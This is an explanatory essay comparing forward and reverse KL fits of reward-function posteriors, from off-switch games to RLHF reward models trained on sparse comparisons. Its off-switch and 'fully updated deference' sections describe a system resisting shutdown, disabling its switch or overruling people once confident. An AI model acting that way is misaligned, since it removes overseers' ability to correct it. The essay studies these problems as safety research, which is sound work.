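The most common decision rule is to choose the option with the highest expected reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected reward depends only on the mean weights, so a taxi with a very broad posterior makes the same choices as one that is certain the weights equal the posterior means. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as well known for sequential decisions too, provided the agent cannot learn more about the reward.

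The passenger's reward from music is w, and p puts 60% of its probability in a hump near 2 and 40% in a hump near −2. Silence has reward 0 and the mean of w is 0.4, so a taxi that can't ask the passenger should play music. It will annoy four passengers in ten, the same number as a taxi with a single estimate of 0.4.

The direction of KL still matters here because it affects the mean. Suppose the taxi could also play a podcast with a known reward of 1. Music has an expected reward of 0.4 under both p and the forward fit, so the taxi plays the podcast. Under the reverse fit, music has an expected reward of 2, so the taxi plays music and loses 0.6 on average. A Gaussian forward fit preserves the mean of every weight, even if it is factorised. When rewards are linear in the weights, the option with the highest expected reward under the fit is therefore also the best option under p. This advantage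 of forward KL doesn't depend on breadth, since a single estimate at the posterior mean would have it too.

### The off-switch game

The spread starts to matter when the system can learn something before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study the simplest case, a game between a robot and a human with an off switch. The robot has an action in mind, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can

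- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0; or
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0).

The robot has no interests of its own. It wants the outcome to be good for the human, and the question is whether that gives it a reason to wait. Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The advantage of waiting over the better of the robot's other two options is

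Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A human who never makes mistakes allows the action exactly when U is positive, so the first term becomes E[max(U, 0)]. Δ can then never be negative, because the human's decision loses nothing when U is positive and prevents a loss when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both cases. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

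The taxi can play the same game by asking "Shall I put some music on?" Here the value of asking is

E[max(w, 0)] − max(E[w], 0)

The value of asking is 0.80 under the exact posterior. A taxi that can't ask will play music, so asking helps only if the passenger dislikes music. The probability of that is 0.4, and asking then avoids a loss of about 2. The value of asking is 0.62 under the forward fit and about 0.000004 under the reverse fit.

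Suppose the question is a slight nuisance that lowers the reward by 0.1. With either the exact posterior or the forward fit, the taxi asks, and its expected reward is 1.1. With the reverse fit, it plays music without asking, and its expected reward is 0.4. In this example, the safety argument works as its advocates claim.

The forward fit undervalues the question, even though its mean and variance are correct. Since max(w, 0) equals (|w| + w)/2, the value of asking can also be written as

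(E|w| − |E[w]|) / 2

Under p, w is almost always about 2 away from zero, so E|w| is 2. The forward fit puts much of its probability near zero, where a wrong decision does little harm, so its E|w| is only 1.65. If asking a question carried a penalty of 0.7, a taxi using the forward fit would wrongly decide not to ask.

There is a way to guard against this. E|w| can never exceed the square root of E[w²], so for any distribution with mean μ and variance σ² the value of asking is at most

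(√(μ² + σ²) − |μ|) / 2

which comes to 0.83 here. A forward fit has the right μ and σ², so this upper bound holds for p as well, whatever shape p has. A designer who would rather ask too often than too rarely could use 0.83 in place of 0.62. The same formula applied to the reverse fit gives 0.03, which is far below the true value, because the reverse fit has the wrong mean and variance.

The guard depends on the fit having the right variance for the decision, which a factorised fit often lacks. In the earlier example with twenty correlated weights, the first of two options was better by 9 on average, with a true standard deviation of 14.5. Asking the passenger which option is better is worth about 2.4. The factorised forward fit, with a standard deviation of 4.5, puts that value at 0.04, and the factorised reverse fit puts it at 0.003. If asking reduces the reward by 0.1, the taxi won't ask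 under either fit, so the smaller error from mass covering doesn't help the passenger.

### People who give wrong answers

Deferring to someone who makes mistakes can be worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge it, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

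To study less extreme cases, they assume that the human allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β here means more mistakes, whereas in the Boltzmann model it means fewer. With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model for a choice between the action and doing nothing. The value of asking about music falls from 0.80 to 0.57 under the exact posterior, and from 0.62 to 0.43 under the forward fit. Under the reverse fit it becomes −0.23, because the taxi is nearly certain that the passenger likes music and the only effect it expects from asking is an occasional mistaken "no". The taxi would therefore avoid the question even if there were no penalty for asking.

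For Gaussian beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the value of waiting into two parts:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

The slope π′ measures how strongly the human's decision depends on U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if these interventions were random, like a power cut. The first term is what it gains because they are not random, which is proportional to the variance of the belief. The difference is 0.61 − 0.18 = 0.43 for the forward fit and 0.03 − 0.26 = −0.23 for the reverse fit.

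That formula requires a Gaussian, and the music posterior isn't one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief and describes human error by the probability of a correct decision. Its expressions imply that asking is better than acting when the harm prevented by correct refusals exceeds the benefit lost to mistaken ones. If the passenger is equally likely to answer correctly whether or not they like music, this condition gives how accurate they must be for asking to be worthwhile.

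| | Posterior p | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of asking, no mistakes | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.000004 |
| Value of asking, Bradley–Terry mistakes | 0.57 | 0.43 | −0.23 |
| Accuracy needed for asking to beat playing music | 60% | 62% | 99.9998% |

The last row perhaps shows most clearly what is wrong with the reverse fit. Very few people answer any question with 99.9998% accuracy, so a taxi using this fit would overrule almost everyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which a robot is completely certain of the reward function and waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly shows that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the reward function.

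Calibrated uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the human's interventions must also be informative, and that deference weakens if either condition is missing. It also cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that, when people are not perfectly rational, a system that infers their preferences and acts on them can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. So a system that declines to obey may be right rather than overconfident, and it can be hard to tell which from the outside.

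Making the system as uncertain as possible can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy observation of the customer's preference. The robot's incentive to wait kept rising with the variance of its belief, but the customer got the most value on average when that variance equalled the variance of the true posterior. Variance beyond that point reduced the value, and reduced it more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The researchers conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. A factorised forward fit can be overconfident when comparing some options and underconfident when comparing others.

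### Rare and extreme reward functions

The argument from averaging worked earlier because the two reward functions cancelled out at the extreme, but this won't always happen. Suppose 99.9% of the posterior gives the rebuilt world a reward of −100, and the remaining 0.1% gives it a million. The average is about 900, so a system that maximises expected reward would rebuild the world, despite assigning a 99.9% probability to this being bad.

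Mass covering doesn't help with this and can make it worse. A forward fit with the right mean reproduces the 900. A reverse fit would probably drop the remote 0.1%, so an agent using it would leave the world alone. That is lucky if the rare reward function is an artefact of poor extrapolation, but it could be a disaster if that function is right.

The system could use the median reward instead of the mean, which gives −100 in this example. But the median can ignore a large minority. If 60% of the belief gives an action +1 and 40% gives it −1,000, the median is +1. Another option is to rescale every reward function to the same range so that none dominates through its size, though this also discards real differences in how much is at stake. A third is to choose a prior that makes the system very uncertain about outcomes far from its data, and to have it do nothing when it is very uncertain.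 This seems the most promising of the three, but the safety then comes from a decision rule that penalises uncertainty rather than from averaging.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider how averaging can fail even without extreme values. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories fit the data equally well, one of whom is right. If the committee averages its predictions, the expert who is right may be outvoted. A safe bound would be the highest probability of harm that any expert gives. Since real theories are not equally plausible, Bengio and colleagues instead find the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm, and use that theory's prediction.

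With three theories, the difference can be large:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.0039 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The average probability of harm is 1.35%, which a designer might accept. The cautious rule selects theory C and gives an estimate of 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent observations from a fixed source, this kind of estimate eventually stays at or above the true probability of harm, provided the true theory is among the candidates and has a non-zero prior. The theorem does not specify how many observations are needed to guarantee this.

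The rule is very sensitive to the quality of q, because worst-case decisions need the small probabilities to be roughly right. If a reverse fit drops theory C, the rule selects B and reports 1%. A forward fit would keep C, but if it gave C a probability of 0.4% instead of 1%, the product would fall to 0.0036 and the rule would again select B. An error of this size is possible, since the factorised forward fit earlier gave only 1/16 to a passenger with a probability of 1/4.

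### Uncertainty can make an option look better

Some decision rules favour uncertain options, whereas in the cases so far more uncertainty has led to more caution or, at worst, no change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, developers fit a reward function to human comparisons. They then train a policy, the rule that produces the model's outputs, to score well on that function, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference version. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive two ways to replace an output's uncertain reward r with a single number.

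The first comes from a standard way of turning control into probability, in which each output has a probability proportional to exp(r/c) of being "optimal", where c is the strength of the penalty. Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward gives an effective reward of

c log E[exp(r/c)]

The exponential function curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality, uncertainty about r raises the effective reward above the mean of r. If r is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is exactly μ + σ²/(2c). An output whose reward is very uncertain can therefore score higher than one whose reward is high and nearly certain.

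The second answer imagines an adversary who can shift the distribution of r towards low values but pays c times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst the adversary can do is

−c log E[exp(−r/c)]

which is never above the mean, and which equals μ − σ²/(2c) for a Gaussian. As c grows, both formulas approach the mean. As c shrinks, the pessimistic one approaches the lowest reward that the distribution allows. Hahami and colleagues show that several rules that researchers had proposed for combining reward models are limits or approximations of this one formula.

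The two formulas give very different results for the music example with c = 1. The last row shows a simpler way to be cautious, which is to use the reward that w has a 5% chance of falling below.

| | Posterior p | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Optimistic reward | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Pessimistic reward | −1.2 | −1.6 | 1.9 |
| Reward with a 5% chance of something lower | −2.6 | −2.9 | 1.2 |

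With the pessimistic rule, the taxi keeps the music off if it uses p or the forward fit, but plays it if it uses the reverse fit. Here the forward fit produces the caution that advocates of mass covering want. With the optimistic rule, the forward fit leads the taxi to prefer music to the podcast, which has a reward of 1, because the fit is broad. With a narrow belief centred on 0.4, the taxi would have chosen the podcast. A designer who switched from reverse to forward KL and kept an optimistic rule might therefore make the system more inclined to gamble.

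The forward fit exaggerates in both directions because its tails extend beyond the two humps. Hahami and colleagues find a similar effect in an example where eight of ten reward models score a suspect output highly and two flag it. When c is small, the Gaussian formula gives a reward below the lowest of the ten scores, which no distribution over those scores could justify. A Gaussian has no lowest value, so its pessimistic reward falls without limit as c approaches zero. A strict worst-case rule applied to a Gaussian fit would therefore reject every option whose reward is at all uncertain. A designer who wants to avoid worst cases also has to decide how implausible a case must be before the system may ignore it.

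### When there is nothing left to ask

Asking is valuable only for the information it provides, so its value falls as there is less left to learn. If evidence raised the probability that the passenger likes music to 99.9%, the question would be worth only 0.002. A contributor to the forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* says that replacing a known reward function with a distribution makes a difference only while there is still something to learn about the reward.

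The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, turned this into an objection to the research programme of Russell's group at Berkeley. The objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. A system uncertain about human values may do better by avoiding shutdown, gathering all the evidence it can and then acting on what it has learned. Once it has gathered that evidence, it has no further reason to defer. A system that foresees this may resist shutdown from the start, because shutdown would prevent it from using what it expects to learn.

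Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the off switch is the only source of information about the objective. They note that if there were other sources, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. For example, a taxi could play ten seconds of music and use a camera to watch the passenger's face. If the camera is as reliable as the passenger's answer and less of a nuisance, the taxi gains nothing by asking permission.

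Giving the system uncertainty that it can never resolve doesn't help either. If no evidence could separate two reward functions, the passenger's answer can't either, and the system will maximise their average. Deference therefore requires uncertainty that people can resolve and that the system can't resolve as easily without them. The breadth of q shows how uncertain the system is, but not whether its uncertainty is of this kind.

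Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates another difficulty with the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. A forward-KL fit could cover every plausible colour and still assign zero probability to people not wanting paperclips.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that a system has not necessarily failed when it stops deferring. If its prior includes the right reward function and it updates correctly, it will stop deferring only when deferring would make people worse off by their own standards. In their view, an AI that wrongly refuses shutdown has a bad prior or mistaken beliefs about the world, and those would be problems for almost any approach to alignment. Critics usually answer that nobody knows how to write a prior and a model of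 human behaviour that would lead to the right values given unlimited data. People want an off switch because the learning may have gone wrong, and a system that is very confident in the wrong values will not defer.

The disagreement is partly about timing. If that limit is a long way off, useful uncertainty may last while systems are still learning and people still have information the systems lack. Even critics of the approach can accept it as a stopgap. During that period, forward KL can keep a system from dropping a plausible reward function from its approximation and, as a result, no longer consulting people before the evidence justifies stopping.

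### Judging an approximation by its decisions

All these cases suggest a different way to judge q. What matters is how much worse the system's decisions are when it uses q in place of p, and neither KL divergence measures that directly. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, developed this idea in 2011. Let L(w, a) be the loss from taking action a when the truth is w. Let a_p be the action with the lowest expected loss under p, and a_q the best action under q. They measure the quality of q by

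d(p, q) = E_p[L(w, a_q)] − E_p[L(w, a_p)]

Both averages are over p, because p represents the actual evidence. In the music example, when the taxi can't play the podcast or ask, d is 0 for both fits, because both lead the taxi to play music, as p does. Once the podcast is available, d is 0 for the forward fit and 0.6 for the reverse fit. If the taxi can ask, with a penalty of 0.1, d is 0 for the forward fit and 0.7 for the reverse fit. Whether a fit does harm therefore depends on the decision it is used for.

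Lacoste-Julien and colleagues note that forward KL is a special case of d. If the task is to report a probability distribution, and the loss is −log of the density reported at the truth, then d(p, q) equals KL(p||q). This is a good argument for forward KL when nobody yet knows what decisions the belief will support. A taxi will face many choices that its designers did not foresee, so a general-purpose report of its uncertainty is sensible to have. But forward KL can still fail badly for any particular decision.

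Their example is a nuclear power plant with an unknown temperature. Shutting the plant down has a moderate cost, and leaving it on above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The posterior has a large hump at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical point. To put numbers on it, let the posterior be

p = 0.97 N(0, 1) + 0.03 N(10, 0.25)

with the critical temperature at 9, a shutdown cost of 1 and a meltdown cost of 100. The true probability of being above 9 is 2.9%, so leaving the plant on has an expected cost of 2.9 and the operator should shut it down. The best reverse fit covers the large hump and gives essentially no chance of a meltdown. The forward fit matches the overall mean and variance, yet it puts the chance at about 1 in 200,000. Both fits tell the operator to leave the plant on.

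The forward fit fails because its variance is spread across the whole range, and a Gaussian's tail is very thin 4.4 standard deviations from the mean. Mass covering preserves a second hump much better when it has 40% of the probability than when it has 3%, but the small hump may be the one that matters for safety.

A loss-calibrated method tries to account for the losses from different errors when it fits q. The algorithm of Lacoste-Julien and colleagues alternates between fitting q to a version of p that gives extra weight to values of w where the current action has high utility, and using q to update the action. On 100 small synthetic classification datasets, it often did slightly better than a standard method that places a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior, mainly when the two kinds of error had unequal losses.

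But expectation propagation did best overall, even though it takes no account of the losses. It approximately minimises forward KL. When one kind of error was penalised twenty times as heavily as the other, and the test data resembled the training data, its average excess risk was 0.0033 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.19 for the other two methods. This is some of the more direct evidence that forward KL leads to better decisions. However, the posterior in these experiments had a single peak, so they did not test how q behaves when the posterior has two distant peaks. The authors also suggest that expectation propagation may just be particularly good for this type of model.

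*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) combines loss calibration with expectation propagation by adding the utility function as one more factor. In its version of the reactor problem, again with a two-humped posterior, only this method shut the reactor down. Ordinary variational inference, ordinary expectation propagation and loss-calibrated variational inference all left it on. The fitted distribution looked nothing like the posterior, but Morais and Pillow consider this unimportant: "Matching probability density is not important—matching actions is." The gains in their classification experiments were modest.

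Applying this to reward learning is harder than applying it to the reactor. The operator knows how bad a meltdown would be and is unsure only about the temperature, but for the taxi, the losses themselves are uncertain because they depend on w. The method can still be applied formally, with L(w, a) as the negative of the reward that w gives to action a. But the calibrated distribution then gives extra weight to reward functions that give the action being considered a high reward. If the utility of playing music is 10 + w, for instance, the weight on passengers who like music rises from 60% to 69%. That distribution is a tool for choosing an action. If a system later used it as its belief about the passenger, it would become more confident that the passenger likes music just because it had considered playing some. Morais and Pillow's algorithm keeps a separate approximation to the posterior,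 without the utility factor, and a system that has to decide whether to ask would need to use that one.

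## Reward models trained on few comparisons

The choice between forward and reverse KL arises only when a system approximates a posterior over reward functions, and most reward models used to train language models don't do this. In RLHF, the reward model is typically a neural network, and developers keep only the single reward function that training produces. KL divergences appear at two points in this process, but neither measures how well a distribution over reward functions covers the plausible ones.

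### What the two training stages minimise

The first stage fits the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood. Let d be the reward of the option a person chose minus the reward of the other option. The model gives that choice a probability of σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where σ is the logistic function. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(d), and training lowers the average loss.

Suppose people compared options A and B ten times and chose A eight times. Write f for the recorded share of 0.8 and s for the model's predicted probability of A. The average loss is

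−f log s − (1 − f) log(1 − s) = H(f) + f log(f / s) + (1 − f) log((1 − f) / (1 − s))

H(f), the entropy of the recorded answers, is 0.50 here and does not depend on s. The other two terms sum to the forward KL from the recorded answers to the predicted ones, which is zero at s = 0.8, where the reward gap is log 4, or 1.39, and 0.43 at s = 0.99. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the whole training loss is a constant plus an average of such divergences, with each pair weighted in proportion to how often people compared it. If people do not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, training converges to whichever available model has the lowest average divergence. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.066 when the assumption failed and 0.028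 when it held.

This stage covers the answers people chose, but not the range of reward functions that could explain their choices. A model that nearly ruled out B would have a high loss because people chose B twice. But training ends at a single reward gap of 1.39, and the trained model keeps no information about other gaps, although 0.5 and 2.5 are each nearly half as likely as 1.39 to produce the same choices.

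The second stage trains the policy against that fixed reward function R. The usual objective is

J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − c KL(π||π_ref)

where y is an output, π_ref is the reference policy and c is the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = c log Z − c KL(π||π*), with π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y) / c) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Maximising J therefore minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the target π*. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat π_ref as a prior, the reward as evidence and π* as a posterior. Their posterior is over outputs and takes R as given. They also distinguish between choosing the wrong target and approximating the right one badly. An error in R makes the target wrong, so no choice of divergence at this stage can correct it.

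The direction of KL at each stage depends on whether engineers have samples from the target or a formula for it, rather than on how cautious they want the system to be. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) shows that, within a broad family of divergences, forward KL is the only one whose gradient engineers can estimate from samples of the target alone. In the first stage, they have samples of people's answers but no formula for their probabilities. In the second, they have a formula for π*, up to Z, but no easy way to sample from it.

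*Beyond RLHF* (2025) instead treats the pipeline as an attempt to learn one ideal language model. It assumes that people tend to prefer the outputs to which this model would give more probability, and derives three training objectives, including a form of maximum likelihood and one that minimises a reverse KL. For all three, the forward KL from the ideal model to the trained one falls at least as fast as 1/n with n comparisons, provided that the ideal model is among the candidates and the comparisons cover the relevant outputs. Minimising reverse KL can therefore come with a guarantee about forward KL. But the guarantee concerns a single estimate, and a system with few comparisons still has no description of what else the ideal model might be.

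### Certainty from one comparison

When people have compared a pair only once, the recorded share f is 0 or 1, and no finite reward gap d can reproduce it. If the person chose A over B, the loss −log σ(d) keeps falling as d grows, from 0.69 at d = 0 to 0.13 at d = 2, 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.000045 at d = 10. The fit therefore keeps improving as the predicted probability of choosing A approaches 1, even though the person has chosen it only once.

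The same thing can happen in larger datasets. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) builds on a condition that Ford published in 1957. The estimates are all finite unless the items can be divided into two groups such that every comparison between the groups went the same way. The fitted probability that one item beats another depends on whether a chain of wins connects them. If chains run in both directions, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only from the first item to the second, the first item's probability of winning is exactly 1. If no chain connects the two items, every probability fits the data equally well.

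Comparison data for language models typically contain only one comparison per prompt, according to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026). If every output had its own freely adjustable reward, the model would be certain about each pair that people had judged, but the relative rewards it gave to outputs for different prompts would be arbitrary.

Sharing features between outputs helps only if there are enough comparisons. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of twenty features and people have made fifteen comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent. Some weight vector w then gives the chosen option a higher reward in all fifteen. Scaling w up pushes the predicted probability of each of these choices towards 1, so maximum likelihood again has no finite estimate.

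*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a three-option example of how a single comparison can mislead a policy. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first two options a thousand times, and the first and third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third option wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood gives it an infinitely higher reward than the first, regardless of the thousand other comparisons, and a policy trained on the estimate picks the third option, whose true reward is 0.

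If every comparison between two outputs favours the same one, the fitted reward gap between them can be infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty on the policy does not protect against this. With an infinite gap, the best policy never produces the losing output, however large the penalty's coefficient c is. Unanimous answers are common in small samples. If people prefer A with probability 0.8, three independent answers all favour A about half the time.

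In practice, developers never reach the infinite optimum. Zhu and colleagues report that a reward model's loss on new comparisons can start to rise after a single pass through the training data, so developers generally stop there. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial because it keeps the rewards finite and the KL penalty effective. Direct preference optimisation lacks this protection because it trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose using the probability of being preferred as the reward. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so an output's probability relative to another can grow by a factor of at most exp(1/c), where c is the weight on the KL penalty.

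Early stopping limits the reward gap, but the gap then depends on how long training ran as well as on people's answers. Zhu and colleagues instead gradually replace the recorded answers with the model's own predictions, which reduces the influence of rarely compared pairs. Either remedy can leave such a pair with a moderate gap that looks the same in the reward function as one based on a thousand comparisons.

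Existing theory is of limited help with such sparse data. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on cases where the numbers of items and comparisons both grow without limit. Other results cover sparser comparisons, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the classical theory does not apply directly to reward models, because a single network must score every prompt and output.

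### What a prior changes

A prior on the reward gap gives the single comparison a finite answer. Suppose that, before the comparison, d has a N(0, 1) distribution with density φ. Since the prior is symmetric, each answer is equally likely in advance, so P(D) is ½ and the posterior density is 2φ(d)σ(d). Integration by parts gives its mean as

2E[dσ(d)] = 2E[σ′(d)] = 0.41

where the averages are over the prior. The average of d² stays at 1, so the variance is 1 − 0.41² = 0.83. The probability that the person would give the same answer again is

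2E[σ(d)²] = 1 − 2E[σ′(d)] = 0.59

because σ² = σ − σ′. One comparison has therefore moved the prediction from 0.5 to 0.59, whereas maximum likelihood moves it to 1. The posterior still gives a probability of about one third to d being negative, which would mean that the person really prefers the option they turned down.

Most of this improvement comes from the prior and does not require a distribution over d. A developer who kept only the posterior's peak, at d = 0.40, would predict the same answer with probability 0.60. After ten unanimous answers, the peak is at 1.6 and the prediction is 0.84. A point estimate with a suitable prior can therefore make sensible predictions about a pair that people have already compared. But it does not show how uncertain those predictions are, and a system needs that information to decide whether to ask again.

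The direction of KL hardly matters here. The posterior is so close to a Gaussian that the best forward and reverse fits both have mean 0.41 and variance 0.83, to two decimal places.

The width of the prior matters much more. With a wider prior, N(0, 100), one comparison gives a posterior mean of 7.9 and a 0.92 probability of the same answer again. A typical gap under that prior is around 10, and under the Bradley–Terry model people almost never choose wrongly when the gap is that large. A designer who widens the prior on rewards to be cautious can therefore make the system more confident in each answer.

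### Comparisons that leave a question open

When a reward function has more than one weight, a dataset can pin down one combination of the weights and give no information about another. Let w₁ be the value that a taxi passenger puts on a unit of speed and w₂ the value of a unit of smoothness, with independent N(0, 1) priors. In every comparison, one ride is a unit faster and the other a unit smoother. The answers depend only on w₁ − w₂, so they show which of the two the passenger values more but give no information about w₁ + w₂, the value of having both.

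To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat all the comparisons as one measurement of w₁ − w₂ with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same kind of approximation, because a Gaussian prior then gives a Gaussian posterior with a simple formula.

Before the measurement, the sum and difference of the two weights are independent, each with variance 2. Precisions add, so the variance of the difference falls to 1 / (1/2 + 1/0.1) = 0.095, while the variance of the sum stays at 2. For the separate weights, the posterior precision matrix has 11 on the diagonal and −10 elsewhere. Inverting it gives a variance of 0.52 for each weight and a correlation of 0.91 between them.

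A factorised forward fit keeps each weight's variance of 0.52. It treats the weights as independent, so their sum and difference each have a variance of 1.05. A factorised reverse fit gives each weight a variance of 1/11, so the sum and difference each have a variance of 0.18.

Suppose the taxi can offer a premium ride that is one unit faster and one unit smoother than the standard ride, at a price that lowers the reward by 1. The passenger should take it if w₁ + w₂ is greater than 1. If the measured difference is zero, every mean is zero and the results are as follows.

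| | Variance of w₁ + w₂ | Variance of w₁ − w₂ | Chance that the premium ride is worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2.0 | 2.0 | 24% |
| Posterior | 2.0 | 0.095 | 24% |
| Full-covariance Gaussian, either direction | 2.0 | 0.095 | 24% |
| Factorised forward fit | 1.05 | 1.05 | 16% |
| Factorised reverse fit | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1% |

The comparisons provide no information about the premium ride, yet the reverse KL fit nearly rules it out. The forward KL fit is also overconfident, though far less so. Fitting a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix recovers the posterior exactly in either direction, because that family contains the posterior.

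More data of the same kind make the reverse fit worse. If the noise variance fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the exact variance of w₁ + w₂ would still be 2.0, but the reverse fit would put it at 0.002. The forward fit would not put that variance below 1.0, but it would also put the variance of w₁ − w₂ at 1.0, when the true value is about 0.001. A taxi using the forward fit would therefore remain uncertain about w₁ − w₂ even though the data had settled it.

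Both factorised fits also lose the information that a system needs to choose its next question. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes preference-based learning as a process in which the system alternates between asking the user to compare two options and updating its distribution over w. The exact posterior shows that the taxi should ask about the premium ride next. Under either factorised fit, the sum and the difference are equally uncertain, so the fit gives no reason to prefer that question to another comparison of speed with smoothness.

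If the taxi does ask about speed and smoothness together, and learns w₁ + w₂ with a noise variance of 0.1, the precision matrix becomes 21 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The weights are now independent, so the factorised family can represent their distribution and all the fits agree. This one question also reduces both variances in the table to 0.095.

A maximum-likelihood reward model doesn't estimate a variance, but it still assigns a value to w₁ + w₂. Gradient updates always change w₁ and w₂ by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum stays at its initial value. Whether the model recommends the premium ride therefore depends on the initial weights.

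Pukdee and colleagues propose a general measure of this problem, called connectivity. For each pair of candidate reward functions, it compares how strongly the training comparisons separate the two functions with how much the two functions disagree on the outputs that will matter later. Connectivity is the worst case over all pairs. When the reward is linear in the features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. With only speed-against-smoothness comparisons, that eigenvalue is zero, and their error bound is infinite no matter how many comparisons people make.

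They also measured connectivity on real data. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the lowest connectivity and gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. SHP had the highest connectivity and gave 78%. UltraFeedback itself had lower connectivity than SHP but larger reward gaps, and training on it gave 82%. These results suggest that the kind of comparison can matter as much as the number, though the experiment covered only four datasets and the test labels came from another reward model.

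### Why a linear reward model has one peak

The best-known argument for forward KL involves a posterior with several peaks, of which a reverse fit keeps only one. That cannot happen with a linear reward, a Gaussian prior and a fixed noise level. Let xᵢ be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one in comparison i. With an N(0, I) prior,

log p(w) = constant − ½|w|² + Σᵢ log σ(xᵢ·w)

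The second derivative of log σ(z) is −σ(z)σ(−z), which is always negative, and xᵢ·w is linear in w, so every term in the sum is concave (it never curves upwards). The prior term is strictly concave, which makes the whole log posterior strictly concave. The posterior is therefore log-concave and has at most one peak, and the prior ensures that this peak exists. The result holds for any number of comparisons, even contradictory ones, and a different fixed noise level only rescales the xᵢ.

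*DT-PBO* (2025) describes a standard method in preference learning that places a Gaussian prior on a whole reward function, then approximates the intractable posterior by a Gaussian centred at its peak. This is at least a reasonable starting point when the posterior has a single peak, which helps to explain why such simple approximations are common.

The two KL fits can differ even when the posterior has a single peak. The two-feature posterior had one peak, and the factorised reverse fit was still badly overconfident. Skewness can also make the fits differ. With the broad N(0, 100) prior, the posterior after one comparison has a sharp edge near zero and a long tail to the right. The forward Gaussian fit has a variance of about 38 and the reverse fit about 28. The true probability that d is negative is 5.5%, while the forward fit gives 10% and the reverse fit 7%. The reverse fit is narrower,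 but it is closer to the truth about which option the person prefers, and it is not overconfident about that preference.

### When several peaks return

A neural network reward function is not linear in its weights, and its posterior usually has many peaks. Many of these are duplicates. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the reward function unchanged, so a layer of ten units has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent arrangements. A reverse fit can keep one arrangement without losing any information about the reward function. A forward Gaussian fit to all of them would be centred on a network whose hidden units are identical, which is probably a poor reward function. The peaks worth keeping have reward functions that agree on the recorded comparisons but disagree elsewhere, and a KL divergence over network weights cannot distinguish these peaks from duplicates.

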